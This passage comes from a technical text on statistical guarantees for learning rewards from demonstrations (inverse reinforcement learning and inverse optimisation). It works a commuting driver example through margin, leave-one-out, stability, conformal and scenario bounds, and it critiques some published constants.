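Online-to-batch conversion turns these tests into a guarantee. Given the earlier trips, the loss of θₜ on trip t differs from its expected loss only by chance, and the chance errors average out much as they do for independent trips. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. For planning losses between 0 and 1, it gives with probability at least 1 − δ

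average expected loss of θ₁, …, θₙ ≤ (1/n) Σ Lₜ(θₜ) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where Lₜ(θₜ) is the planning loss on trip t. The left-hand side is the expected loss of a weight vector drawn at random from the n that the pass produced. For the driver with δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.055. The perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes in 500 trips, so its expected mismatch is at most 0.20 + 0.055, or about 0.25.

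Maximum margin planning needs a limit on the same sum. An argument that goes back to Zinkevich (2003) gives one for subgradient steps on rₜ alone, without the penalty. Let gₜ = φ(xₜ, y*) − φ(xₜ, yₜ), and let θ* be any fixed weights. After a step of size η,

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² = ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Because rₜ is convex, gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least rₜ(θₜ) − rₜ(θ*). A trip on which θₜ does much worse than θ* therefore moves the weights towards θ*, and this can't go on for long because the distance cannot fall below zero. Summing over all trips from θ₁ = 0 and choosing η = ‖θ*‖/(B√n) gives

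Σ rₜ(θₜ) ≤ Σ rₜ(θ*) + B‖θ*‖√n.

The excess over θ* is the online regret, which differs from the true reward lost by acting on a wrong reward. It grows only like √n, so the average excess per trip shrinks to zero. If θ* satisfies every inequality in the log, the first sum on the right is zero, and because planning loss never exceeds r, the average planning loss is at most B‖θ*‖/√n.

For the driver, suppose that B = 1, the margin is 0.1 and no planning loss exceeds 1. Weights of length 1/0.1 = 10 then satisfy every inequality, and the leading term is 10/√500, or 0.45. Adding the term for chance raises the limit to 0.50. Kitaoka's limit on mismatch was a little lower for two routes per trip and much higher for a hundred, whereas the margin limit does not depend on the number of routes or features. The margin limit is twice the perceptron's, but the argument also covers graded losses and logs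 that no weights fit perfectly.

The theorem in the 2006 paper concerns steps on the full objective, with step size 1/(λt) at trip t. If some θ* meets every inequality, it states

Σ Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ (1 + ln n)/λ + nλ‖θ*‖²,

and, for λ = √(1 + ln n)/(‖θ*‖√n),

Σ Lₜ(θₜ) ≤ ‖θ*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

Substituting this λ into the first formula gives twice the second, so the published constant is too small by a factor of two unless a sharper proof supports it. For the driver, the published formula limits the average loss to at most 1.2, and the substitution limits it to at most 2.4. Both exceed the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no information at n = 500. The theorem also requires only that the features of each state have length at most 1, but the step depends on totals over a whole route. With 40 segments per route, the difference between two totals can be as long as 80.

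In 2007 Ratliff and colleagues added the term Σ rₜ(θ*) for logs without a perfect θ*, and gave a conversion for the average θ̄ of all the weight vectors:

expected planning loss of θ̄ ≤ (1/n) Σ rₜ(θₜ) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Averaging the weights is safe because r is convex, so r at the average weights cannot exceed the average of r. The chance term is 0.11 for the driver, but this value relies on the unstated assumption that r stays below 1. With weights of length 10, violations can reach 11, and the chance term would have to grow in proportion. Drawing one of the n weight vectors at random avoids this problem, because the conversion then needs a limit only on the planning loss.

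The bound has no term for the number of states, and Ratliff and colleagues contrast it with earlier results that contained the logarithm of the number of predicted bits. It doesn't depend on the number of states because the margin is graded. If the gap were 1 for every wrong route, the bound would limit only how often the predicted route differs from the demonstrated one, and a route that differs can be wrong in every segment.

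### A margin in Bellman's condition

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the support vector idea to a different source of uncertainty. The learner is given the demonstrator's action in every state but has to estimate the transition probabilities from observed transitions. The samples counted in their theorems are therefore transitions, not demonstrations.

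Consider S states, A actions and a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator always takes action 1. If P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under action 1, the values of the states under the demonstrator's policy are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Bellman's condition for the policy to be optimal is that, in every state i, no other action a leads to a higher average value of the next state:

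(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))·V ≥ 0,

where Pₐ(i) lists the probabilities of each next state. Since V is linear in R, we can write the left-hand side as F·R, with one vector F for each state and alternative action. The S rewards are now the weights, and the vectors F take the place of the feature differences.

Komanduru and Honorio distinguish three cases by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. If the origin is inside, only the zero reward makes the policy optimal. If it is on the boundary, some non-zero reward also makes the policy optimal, but every such reward leaves a tie between actions. If it is outside, some reward makes the demonstrated action strictly best everywhere. Their assumption of β-strict separability describes this last case and requires that some reward R*, whose absolute values sum to 1, satisfies F·R* ≥ β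 > 0 for every F.

The learner replaces F by its estimate F̂ and minimises ‖R‖₁, the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to F̂·R ≥ 1 for every estimated vector. There is no slack. Suppose each entry of F̂ is within ε of the truth, with ε < β. Then R*/(β − ε) meets all the estimated inequalities, so the learned reward R̂, being the smallest that does, has ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε). Moving from F̂ back to F changes the product by at most ε‖R̂‖₁, so

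F·R̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε),

and this is non-negative once ε ≤ β/2. An estimate that is accurate to half the margin is good enough.

The rest of the proof counts the transitions needed for that accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal under the true transitions if their number N satisfies

N ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((S − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · ln(4SA/δ),

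where α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order S² log(SA)/β². The summary leaves out 1/α. In their proof one action reaches all S states, so α is at most 1/S and the full rate is at least S³.

The constants are also large. The tests used randomly generated problems with five or seven states, as many actions as states, γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. With seven states and δ = 0.05, the formula requires at least 1.4 billion transitions. In the tests, the method succeeded almost every time with slightly more transitions than the paper gives as sufficient, a number apparently calculated from the rate without its constants. An older linear programme by Ng and Russell did much worse on the same data.

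Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a minimum amount of data that any method needs. They construct a family of two-action problems that each require a different reward but have such similar transition probabilities that short records from different problems look alike. By Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify a member of such a family from noisy data, every method then fails at least half the time unless it sees on the order of S log S transitions, where S is the number of states. For 100 states, their formula gives 47 transitions, fewer than one per state.

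The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about S⁴, rather than a single factor of S. The S log S lower bound holds for a margin that shrinks like S^(−3/2), and at that margin the upper bound is of order S⁵ log(SA). A second version of the lower bound is of order log S/(S²β²). Like the upper bound, it contains 1/β², so a small margin does require more data, and the gap between the bounds comes from how they depend on the number of states.

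Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the method to states on an interval. They write the transition densities as sums of k basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and check the inequalities on a finite grid of states. The required number of transitions is of order k² log(k/δ)/(β − cρ)², where c is the grid spacing and ρ bounds how fast the left-hand side of an inequality can change between grid points. Here k replaces S, and the grid reduces the margin from β to β − cρ. With several state dimensions, the complexity grows exponentially unless the problem splits into small parts whose transitions are independent.

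### When margin bounds fail

The best λ or η depends on the margin, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If a learner expects a margin of 1 and the true one is 0.1, its λ is ten times too high. The two terms of the 2006 bound are equal at the best λ, but with this error one shrinks to a tenth of its size and the other grows tenfold, so their sum grows about fivefold. To avoid this, the learner can try ten values and divide δ among them, which only raises the driver's chance term from 0.055 to 0.073. For the Bellman version, Komanduru and Honorio provide a check to run after the reward is learned. The learner calculates ε from the number of transitions, and if ‖R̂‖₁ is well below 1/ε, the reward passes with probability at least 1 − δ, even though β remains unknown.

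Near-ties are a more serious problem. If on one trip the driver's route beats another by only 0.001, the margin of the whole log is at most 0.001 and the leading term rises from 0.45 to 45. Slack limits this increase when near-ties are rare. Weights of length 10 that ignore the near-tie have a violation of 0.99 on that trip, so if 2% of trips are like this, the bound increases by only 0.02. The increase is much larger in a dense city, where almost every trip has a near-equal alternative. Grading the margin by planning loss helps if the near-equal routes share most of their segments, but not if the driver is almost indifferent between the motorway and the coast road. With exact ties, Komanduru and Honorio's method would need infinitely many transitions, because even a tiny estimation error can leave no non-zero reward that fits. Slack also doesn't correct for random mistakes, since max-margin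 losses can favour the wrong weights even with unlimited data.

Margins also depend on the units of the features. With features in minutes and dollars, the feature differences for Monday's and Tuesday's trips are (10, −4) and (−15, 3). The widest margin is 1.16 and the longer difference has length 15.3, so B/μ is about 13. With tolls in cents, B/μ is about 93. The leading term becomes seven times larger and the perceptron's limit about fifty times larger, although the driver's choices and the available rewards are the same. Bounds based on d do not change. For a task with laser scans, Ratliff and colleagues whitened some of the features, rescaling them to vary equally in all directions. The incenter estimator in inverse optimisation instead divides each difference by its length. Whitening makes the result independent of the units, but it also stretches directions in which the features hardly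 vary. If those directions have no influence on the driver's choices, stretching them increases B without widening the margin.

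## Leave-one-out estimates and stability

The held-out test took 100 of the driver's 500 trips away from the learner, and the perceptron's single pass tested most of its weight vectors when they rested on only part of the log. Leave-one-out estimation avoids both costs, because it tests on every trip and always trains on all the others:

1. Remove trip i from the log.
2. Learn a reward from the remaining trips.
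3. Record the loss of that reward on trip i.
4. Return trip i to the log and repeat with the next trip.

The leave-one-out error is the average of the recorded losses. Step 2 has to include every choice that depends on the data. A learner who uses the full log to pick the features or the penalty weight λ, and then refits only the weights, has already used trip i.

### The identity and its limits

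Let the log hold n + 1 independent demonstrations from the same source, and let θ₋ᵢ be the weights learned without demonstration i. Then

E[(1/(n + 1)) Σ loss of θ₋ᵢ on demonstration i] = E[expected loss of a reward learned from n demonstrations].

The weights θ₋ᵢ depend only on the n other demonstrations, so the loss on demonstration i, averaged over all possible logs, equals the average expected loss of a reward learned from n demonstrations. This holds for every i, so the mean of the n + 1 recorded losses has the same expectation. These losses depend heavily on each other, but the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) states the identity for any learner that ignores the order of the data. With 500 trips, the leave-one-out error is an unbiased estimate of the average expected loss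 of a reward learned from 499.

"Unbiased" refers to the average over many logs, and the estimate from a single log can be far off. Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin on every trip to choose between the motorway and the coast road, and the learned reward favours whichever road is more frequent in the log. Any such reward has a mismatch of 1/2. But if the log holds 250 trips of each kind, removing a trip on either road leaves a majority for the other, so the learner gets every omitted trip wrong and the leave-one-out error is 1. About one 500-trip log in 28 splits evenly. All other logs give an error below 1/2, and the average over logs is 1/2, as the identity requires.

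Cross-validation, which removes groups of demonstrations in turn, has the same limitation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population, not the error of the particular model being evaluated. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports a simulation with 90 observations, training on 80 at a time, in which the cross-validation estimate averaged 0.859 and the true error of the fitted models averaged 0.851. This difference was negligible compared with how much the estimate varied between samples.

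### Demonstrations that touch the solution

The support vector learner minimises ‖θ‖² subject to θ·z ≥ 1 for every feature difference z in the log. Its training mismatch is always zero, so errors can appear only on trips left out of training, and most left-out trips cannot produce one.

Deleting a trip leaves θ unchanged if all the trip's inequalities hold strictly, θ·z > 1. If deleting it allowed shorter weights, a small enough step from θ towards those weights would shorten θ while still satisfying the deleted inequalities, so θ would not have been the shortest solution for the full log. The unchanged reward still ranks the deleted trip's route first. Errors can therefore come only from trips with at least one inequality that holds with equality. The differences z in these equalities are the support vectors.

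The leave-one-out mismatch is therefore at most the share of trips that touch the solution. By the identity,

average mismatch after n trips ≤ (average number of touching trips among n + 1)/(n + 1).

If logs of 501 trips have 15 touching trips on average, the limit is 15/501, or about 0.03. The limit may be lower, because leaving out a touching trip does not always change the solution. The solution θ is a sum of touching differences with non-negative coefficients, and by Carathéodory's theorem any such sum in d dimensions can be written using at most d of those differences. These d differences are enough to determine the solution, so at most d trips can change it when left out. For the driver, this gives a limit of 10/501, or about 0.02, on average over logs. Proving a limit that holds for nearly every log requires a further argument about support constraints.

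Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, extend the reasoning to any learner that fits its sample exactly. If the learner trains on all but one of n + 1 demonstrations, only the omitted one can have a positive loss, so an observer who sees the demonstrations and their losses can identify it whenever a loss is positive. The paper shows that the expected loss is at most the information that the losses carry about which demonstration was omitted, divided by ln(n + 1).

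### A leave-one-out inequality without probability

Counting the touching trips treats them all alike, although some influence the weights much more than others. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, use the margin to bound the total influence. Like Langford, they think independence can't be verified, so they first derive an inequality that holds for any separable data set.

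Suppose each trip offers two routes, so that trip i contributes one difference zᵢ. The solution has the form θ = Σ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0 measures the pull of trip i and is positive only if θ·zᵢ = 1. Multiplying both sides by θ gives

Σ αᵢ = ‖θ‖² = 1/μ²,

where μ is the margin. Now leave out trip i, and let sᵢ = max(1 − θ₋ᵢ·zᵢ, 0) be the amount by which the remaining weights miss its inequality. When the trip returns, the weights have to lengthen, and the growth lies between two limits:

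sᵢ²/(2‖zᵢ‖²) ≤ ½‖θ‖² − ½‖θ₋ᵢ‖² ≤ ½αᵢ²‖zᵢ‖².

For the lower limit, repairing a shortfall of sᵢ requires moving the weights by at least sᵢ/‖zᵢ‖. Since θ₋ᵢ is the shortest point of a convex set that also contains θ, the squared length grows by at least the square of that distance. The upper limit comes from duality. Any non-negative coefficients cⱼ on the remaining trips give a lower limit of Σcⱼ − ½‖Σcⱼzⱼ‖² on ½‖θ₋ᵢ‖², and setting cⱼ to the old coefficients αⱼ makes this limit ½‖θ‖² − ½αᵢ²‖zᵢ‖².

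Together the two limits give sᵢ ≤ αᵢ‖zᵢ‖². With B as the length of the longest difference, summing over the log gives

Σ sᵢ ≤ B²‖θ‖² = (B/μ)².

A wrong prediction on an omitted trip means θ₋ᵢ·zᵢ ≤ 0, so sᵢ is at least 1. With B = 1 and μ = 0.1, at most 100 of these predictions can be wrong, however long the log is, which equals the perceptron's limit on mistakes. The limit holds even for a log full of roadworks and repeated commutes, because the proof uses no probability.

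Independence comes in only at the end. If the trips are independent and some fixed weights keep the margin at μ or more on all trips, the identity turns the inequality into

average mismatch ≤ (B/μ)²/n.

Raginsky and Recht write this limit as R²B²/n, where R is the longest difference and their B is the length of weights that satisfy every inequality, which equals 1/μ. In their notation, the driver has R = 1 and B = 10, so the limit is 100/500 = 0.2. Their condition as printed is only that score gaps are non-negative, but the gaps must be at least 1 for the argument to work, because this fixes the scale of the weights.

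Raginsky and Recht credit this bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who proved the leave-one-out inequality for independent data in 1974, and note that no method can do better in expectation on this problem. For the driver, the bound of 0.2 is ten times looser than the count based on d, and would be tighter only with more than 100 features. It also limits only the average over logs, so the mismatch could be 0.4 in half of them, whereas the perceptron's limit of 0.25 holds for at least 95% of logs.

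### What to delete as one unit

A trip with a thousand possible routes contributes 999 differences, each between the chosen route and an alternative. If only one difference is deleted, the learner still sees the chosen route in the other 998. Averaging the error over differences also doesn't measure how often the planner picks the wrong route. If the learned reward ranks one alternative above the driver's route and 998 below it, only 0.1% of the comparisons are wrong, but the planner still picks the wrong route. The learner therefore has to delete the whole trip, including all its alternatives. A trajectory also has to be deleted as a whole, because the remaining turns would reveal where the driver was heading.

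Deleting whole trips does not weaken the deterministic inequality. The main lemma of Raginsky and Recht allows any group of differences to be removed. Applied to the omitted trip's worst alternative, it limits the shortfall to B² times the trip's total pull, and the totals still sum to 1/μ². The limit of 0.2 holds for a thousand routes as well as for two if the margin stays at 0.1, but adding alternatives usually makes the margin smaller.

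When a log contains trips from several people, the same problem arises at the level of the person. Suppose 50 drivers contribute ten trips each, and the feature map gives each driver a separate toll weight. When the learner omits one trip, nine by the same driver remain, and they largely determine that driver's toll weight. The leave-one-out error then estimates performance on new trips by the same 50 drivers. It can be far too low for a new driver, because the learner has no data from which to estimate that driver's toll weight.

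To estimate the error for new drivers, the learner has to remove all ten trips of a driver together, so the log holds 50 independent units instead of 500. With drivers as units, the deterministic inequality allows up to 100 drivers with a wrongly predicted trip, which is no restriction when there are only 50 drivers. A useful bound requires more drivers, because collecting a hundred trips from each of these 50 would still leave it uninformative.

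### Stability and the regularisation weight

The coin-tossing driver's learner fails because deleting a single trip can reverse the reward. Stability bounds can hold with high probability because they exclude such learners. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a learner uniformly stable with parameter τ if, for every possible log, deleting any one demonstration changes the loss on any possible demonstration by at most τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, unlike uniform bounds over a reward class, stability bounds require control only of the weights that the algorithm selects.

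Mismatch is unsuitable here because it jumps between 0 and 1. Its τ is therefore 1 unless the learner returns the same picks whatever the data, in which case τ is 0. The violation from maximum margin planning can replace it, with a planning loss of 1 for every wrong route. This hinge loss is max(1 − θ·z, 0) for the worst alternative of a trip, and it is never smaller than the mismatch. The learner minimises the average hinge loss over the log plus λ‖θ‖², and the guarantee applies to the loss capped at 1.

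Deleting a trip removes one loss with weight 1/n from this objective. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so its minimum cannot move far: the weights change by at most B/(2λn). The loss changes by at most B times that distance, which gives

τ ≤ B²/(2λn).

A heavier penalty therefore makes the learner more stable, as does a longer log. For losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff then prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

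expected loss ≤ empirical loss + 2τ + (4nτ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Replacing one trip by another changes the gap between expected and empirical loss by at most 4τ + M/n. Applying McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for functions of many independent inputs, to this gap gives the last term of the bound. The bound also holds if the leave-one-out error replaces the empirical loss and τ replaces 2τ.

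A heavier penalty also raises the empirical loss. Suppose weights of length 1/μ have no hinge loss on any trip. Their objective is λ/μ², and the learner's is no larger, so the learner's empirical loss is at most λ/μ². On average over logs, the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by at most 2τ, or B²/(λn). The sum of these two bounds is smallest at λ = Bμ/√n, where it equals 2B/(μ√n). For the driver this is 0.89, twice the leading term of the single-pass bound for maximum margin planning.

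The term for chance is much worse. At this λ, τ is 5/√n for the driver, and the part of the 2002 bound that contains it is 24.5 at every n, so more data does not help. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, obtained the first improvement, and Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, came close to the best possible rate. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then removed a further logarithmic factor, and their bound on the gap is of order

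τ ln n ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

The newer proofs use the fact that the effects of the n demonstrations are almost uncorrelated, whereas the older proof allowed for all of them adding up in the same direction. For the driver with δ = 0.05, the first term is 4.2 at 500 trips and 0.21 at a million, before multiplying by constants above ten. Bousquet and colleagues show that the probability inequality behind the bound cannot be improved by more than a factor of ln n, but it is not known whether the bound for learners can be. Like margin bounds, stability bounds do not depend on the number of features or routes, and they apply even when no weights fit the logs perfectly, but with ten features and 500 trips they give no information.

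### Variance and computing cost

The scatter of the leave-one-out error also depends on stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the error's mean squared distance from the expected loss by M²/(2n) + 3Mτ₁, where τ₁ is the average change in the loss on a new demonstration after one deletion. The bound requires only an average change, so it covers mismatch. For the support vector learner with ten features, at most 10 of 500 deletions change the reward, so τ₁ is at most 0.02 and the root-mean-square distance is at most √0.061, or about 0.25. This bound is of little use for estimating a mismatch that averages no more than about 0.02.

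Hoeffding's inequality, which would give a smaller error bar, does not apply because any two of the 500 learned rewards share 498 training trips. Bates and colleagues found that standard confidence intervals for cross-validation can cover the true error far less often than their nominal rate, because the usual variance estimate ignores this overlap. They propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance better, and in many of their examples its intervals had roughly the right coverage.

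Leave-one-out estimation needs 500 fits for the driver's log and would need 110 million for Google's. The support vector learner can skip most of these fits, because a trip with αᵢ‖zᵢ‖² < 1 cannot produce an error when omitted. One fit to the full log therefore gives an upper limit on the leave-one-out mismatch. For other learners, the common shortcut is to split the log into ten groups and remove one group at a time, which takes ten fits on 450 trips each. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this typically overestimates the error slightly, because each reward is learned from a smaller sample.

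### Calibrating a set of rewards

A learner can also use withheld demonstrations to decide how uncertain to be about the weights. In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) consider a platform that recommends routes to many drivers. Each driver chooses the best route according to their own noisy perception of the true costs, so no single weight vector explains all the choices.

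A single estimate can fail badly here. In one example, the lowest-cost options are two corners of a region, and perceived costs vary so that people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. With enough data, minimising the suboptimality loss almost surely returns weights that give every point on the edge between the two corners the same cost. The platform then recommends a random point on that edge. The average loss under the true costs was 3.18 or 35, depending on a parameter that sets the length of the edge, and it can grow without limit.

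Conformal inverse optimisation returns a set of weight vectors rather than a single one. The learner estimates weights θ̄ from the training demonstrations and sets m others aside. For each withheld demonstration, it finds the smallest angle by which θ̄ would have to turn to make the observed choice optimal. It sorts the m angles in increasing order and takes the one at position q(m + 1), rounded up, where q is the desired coverage. The set contains every weight vector of length one within that angle of θ̄. With 100 withheld demonstrations and q = 0.9, this is the 91st smallest angle.

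With probability at least q, the set contains weights that make the next observed choice optimal. This guarantee holds for any q up to m/(m + 1), and its proof relies on the same symmetry as the leave-one-out identity. The next trip and the 100 withheld trips are independent draws from one source, so the next trip's angle is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It is therefore among the 91 smallest with probability at least 91/101.

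This probability averages over the withheld sample as well as the next trip. For one particular set, Lin and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 1/m the coverage differs from q by at most

√((8 ln(m + 1) + 2 ln m)/m) + 2/m.

This is 0.70 at m = 100 and drops below 0.1 only at about 10,000 withheld trips. Coverage is also weaker than accurate prediction, because the set of all directions covers every choice that some weights can explain but doesn't predict any of them.

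The platform recommends the option whose worst cost over the set is lowest. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting loss under both the true and the perceived costs. Both bounds grow with the angle and with the spread of weights that explain a single choice. The bound for the true costs also grows with the distance between the average perceived costs and the true costs. These bounds assume a coverage of exactly 1, which no one can certify from a finite sample.

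They tested the method on simulated shortest-path problems with 120 cost weights and knapsack problems with 10. Each data set held 1,000 decisions, one per simulated person, with 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Coverage on the test decisions met the target with 50 calibration decisions, usually with room to spare, and came closer to it with 100 or 200. The recommendations also beat those from a single estimate, even though that estimate used the calibration data for training:

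| Problem | Reduction in loss under true costs | Reduction in loss under perceived costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20.1–30.4% | 15.0–23.2% |
| Knapsack | 40.3–57.0% | 13.5–20.1% |

With only 160 decisions for training and calibration together, the advantage on shortest paths disappeared because neither step had enough data. Calibration takes little computation, since it needs one fit plus a small separate problem for each withheld decision. Each recommendation is slower, at 0.63 seconds instead of 0.01 for a shortest path. Because every simulated person made one decision, the experiments don't test how well the method works when the same people make repeated decisions.

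The results improved quickly as q rose to 50% and then stayed flat or worsened slightly, so high coverage did not cause the gain. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses decisions with uncertain outcomes rather than unknown rewards. It fixes the size of the set rather than its coverage, estimates upper limits on both the miscoverage and the regret at that size, and traces the trade-off between them.

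## Bounds from the number of demonstrations that determine the reward

The leave-one-out count bounded the driver's mismatch by 10/501, but only on average over logs. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation under randomly drawn constraints, uses the same count to give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

A scenario problem minimises a convex function J of d unknowns under n constraints drawn independently from one source. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti (2008) showed how likely the solution is to violate the next constraint from that source, without any knowledge of the source. Fatemi and colleagues apply this result to inverse optimisation, where the weights are the unknowns and each demonstration adds the constraint that the demonstrated option must be optimal. The weights that satisfy all of a demonstrated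 trip's inequalities form a convex set, so the trip counts as one constraint however many routes it offers.

The learner must fix J before seeing the log and return the consistent weights that minimise J. If J is the length of the weight vector, for example, the learner returns the shortest consistent weights. The normalisation must also be convex, which excludes the usual ‖θ‖ = 1. In their experiments, Fatemi and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, which assumes that the true weights have a positive sum.

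### At most d trips hold the solution in place

A support constraint is a demonstrated trip whose removal changes the learned reward. No log has more than d of them. The leave-one-out count covered only the support vector learner, but the limit holds for any convex J. Let J* be the lowest value of J that the full log allows, so no weights satisfy every trip and also bring J below J*. By Helly's theorem, if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have none in common. The theorem applies to the sets of weights that the individual trips allow, together with the set where J is below J*. The d + 1 sets must include the one where J is below J*, because the learned weights belong to all the others. Hence at most d trips are enough to keep J from falling below J*, and removing any other trip leaves the solution unchanged.

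The step from this count to a probability is easiest when every log of at least d trips has exactly d support constraints. Campi and Garatti call such problems fully supported. Take the reward learned from the first ten trips alone, and let V be its probability of violating a new trip. These ten are the support constraints of the full log exactly when the other 490 trips all satisfy that reward, which for a given V has probability (1 − V)⁴⁹⁰. Since the trips are independent draws from one source, every group of ten is equally likely to be the supporting group, and only one group is. With C(n, d) for the number of groups of d trips among n, this means

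E[(1 − V)ⁿ⁻ᵈ] = 1/C(n, d).

The equation holds for every n ≥ d, and only one distribution of V satisfies all these equations at once, the one with P(V ≤ v) = vᵈ. Adding up over the C(n, d) possible groups then gives the distribution for the full log:

P(violation probability > ε) = C(n, d) ∫ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵈ d vᵈ⁻¹ dv = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the integral runs from ε to 1 and the sum from i = 0 to d − 1. Campi and Garatti also proved that problems with fewer support constraints do no worse, so for them the sum is an upper limit.

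### The bound for the driver

A new trip violates the learned weights when the driver's route is not among the best under them, so the violation probability is the set-level mismatch. Fatemi and colleagues therefore obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, a set-level mismatch of at most ε for any ε that satisfies

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, with i from 0 to d − 1.

The left-hand side is the probability of at most d − 1 heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 10, n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the smallest such ε is 0.031. A simpler but looser version is

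set-level mismatch ≤ (2/n)(d + ln(1/δ)),

or 0.052 for the driver. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves only nine free unknowns, which would lower the exact value to 0.029.

The coin-toss condition also gives the exact limit for a held-out test with d − 1 errors in n trips. The 500 training trips therefore give the same guarantee for the learned reward as 500 fresh trips with nine mistakes would. The scenario bound does not depend on the number of routes, which weakened Kitaoka's bound on mismatch. However, it covers only the weight vector that minimises J, not every consistent one, and it gives no information with fewer than d trips.

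### A guarantee that permits ties

A bound on set-level mismatch does not help in the example of the square, where the learned reward tied all points on the right-hand edge and the expert always picked one of its corners. Each option has a horizontal coordinate a and a vertical coordinate b, both between −1 and 1. The context s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are a, b and s·b. Under the true weights (1, −1, 2), the score is a − b when s = 0, so the expert picks the lower right corner, and a + b when s = 1, so the expert picks the upper right one. The weights (1, 0, 0) produce the tie and are consistent with every possible log, but a learner who uses them and breaks ties at random will almost never pick the expert's corner.

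This can happen even with a reasonable choice of J. Once both contexts have appeared, the shortest consistent weight vector with entries summing to one is (1/2, 0, 1/2). It identifies the upper corner when s = 1, but when s = 0 it scores only the horizontal coordinate, so the points on the edge tie again. The mismatch is then about 1/2, and further demonstrations don't reduce it.

Such ties arise because the minimum of J usually lies on the boundary of the set of consistent weights, where some recorded choice only ties with an alternative. The tie recurs whenever exactly the same context does. A driver whose commute had identical features every morning would face the same tie each day, but if traffic varied, an exact tie on a new trip would be a coincidence.

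### The incenter estimator

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid the boundary with an estimator that demands a strict win over each alternative, in proportion to how much the alternative differs. For every demonstration (x, y) and every alternative y′, the weights must satisfy

θ·(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)) ≥ ‖φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)‖.

No separate normalisation is needed, because θ = 0 fails this condition whenever the options have different features. If J is the squared length, the solution points along the axis of the widest round cone that fits inside the cone of consistent weights, hence the name incenter. In the square example, Fatemi and colleagues give (2, −2, 6) as weights that satisfy the condition. The shortest weights that satisfy it are about (1, −1, 2.41). These are close to the true weights, (1, −1, 2), and give the right corner in both contexts.

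Each demonstration still allows a convex set of weights, so the scenario theorem applies as before. If a new trip satisfies the strict condition, the driver's route scores higher than every alternative with different features, and the planner has no ties to break. The stricter, action-level mismatch is therefore at most the probability that a new trip violates the condition, and the limits of 0.031 and 0.052 still hold. These limits are somewhat loose, because on some trips that violate the condition the driver's route still ranks first, but by less than the required gap.

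This bound does not get worse as the margin shrinks, unlike the bounds in terms of B/μ, because the learner may use weights of any length and can scale any positive gap until it is large enough. The theorem also removes the factor ln(1/ε) that multiplied d in the 2014 bound of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz for finite option sets.

The theorem requires the cone of consistent weights to have an interior. It always does when there are finitely many options and a single best one, because each strict inequality still holds after a small enough change in the weights. It may not when the options form a continuum. For example, if the options fill a disc and the features are the two coordinates, the chosen point on the rim determines the direction of the weights exactly, so the cone is a single ray and no weights satisfy the strict condition. No statistical bound is needed in that case, but the theorem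 also excludes cases where the cone is flat in only some directions.

### Can another method do better?

In general, no learner can guarantee a better rate than d/n. When a context offers two options, with features 0 and s, predicting the choice is the same as classifying s by the sign of θ·s. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in 1989 that no method can do this reliably with fewer than (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. Fatemi and colleagues adopt this result for inverse optimisation. The distribution of contexts that makes learning this hard may depend on the method and on n, so a particular driver may be easier to learn.

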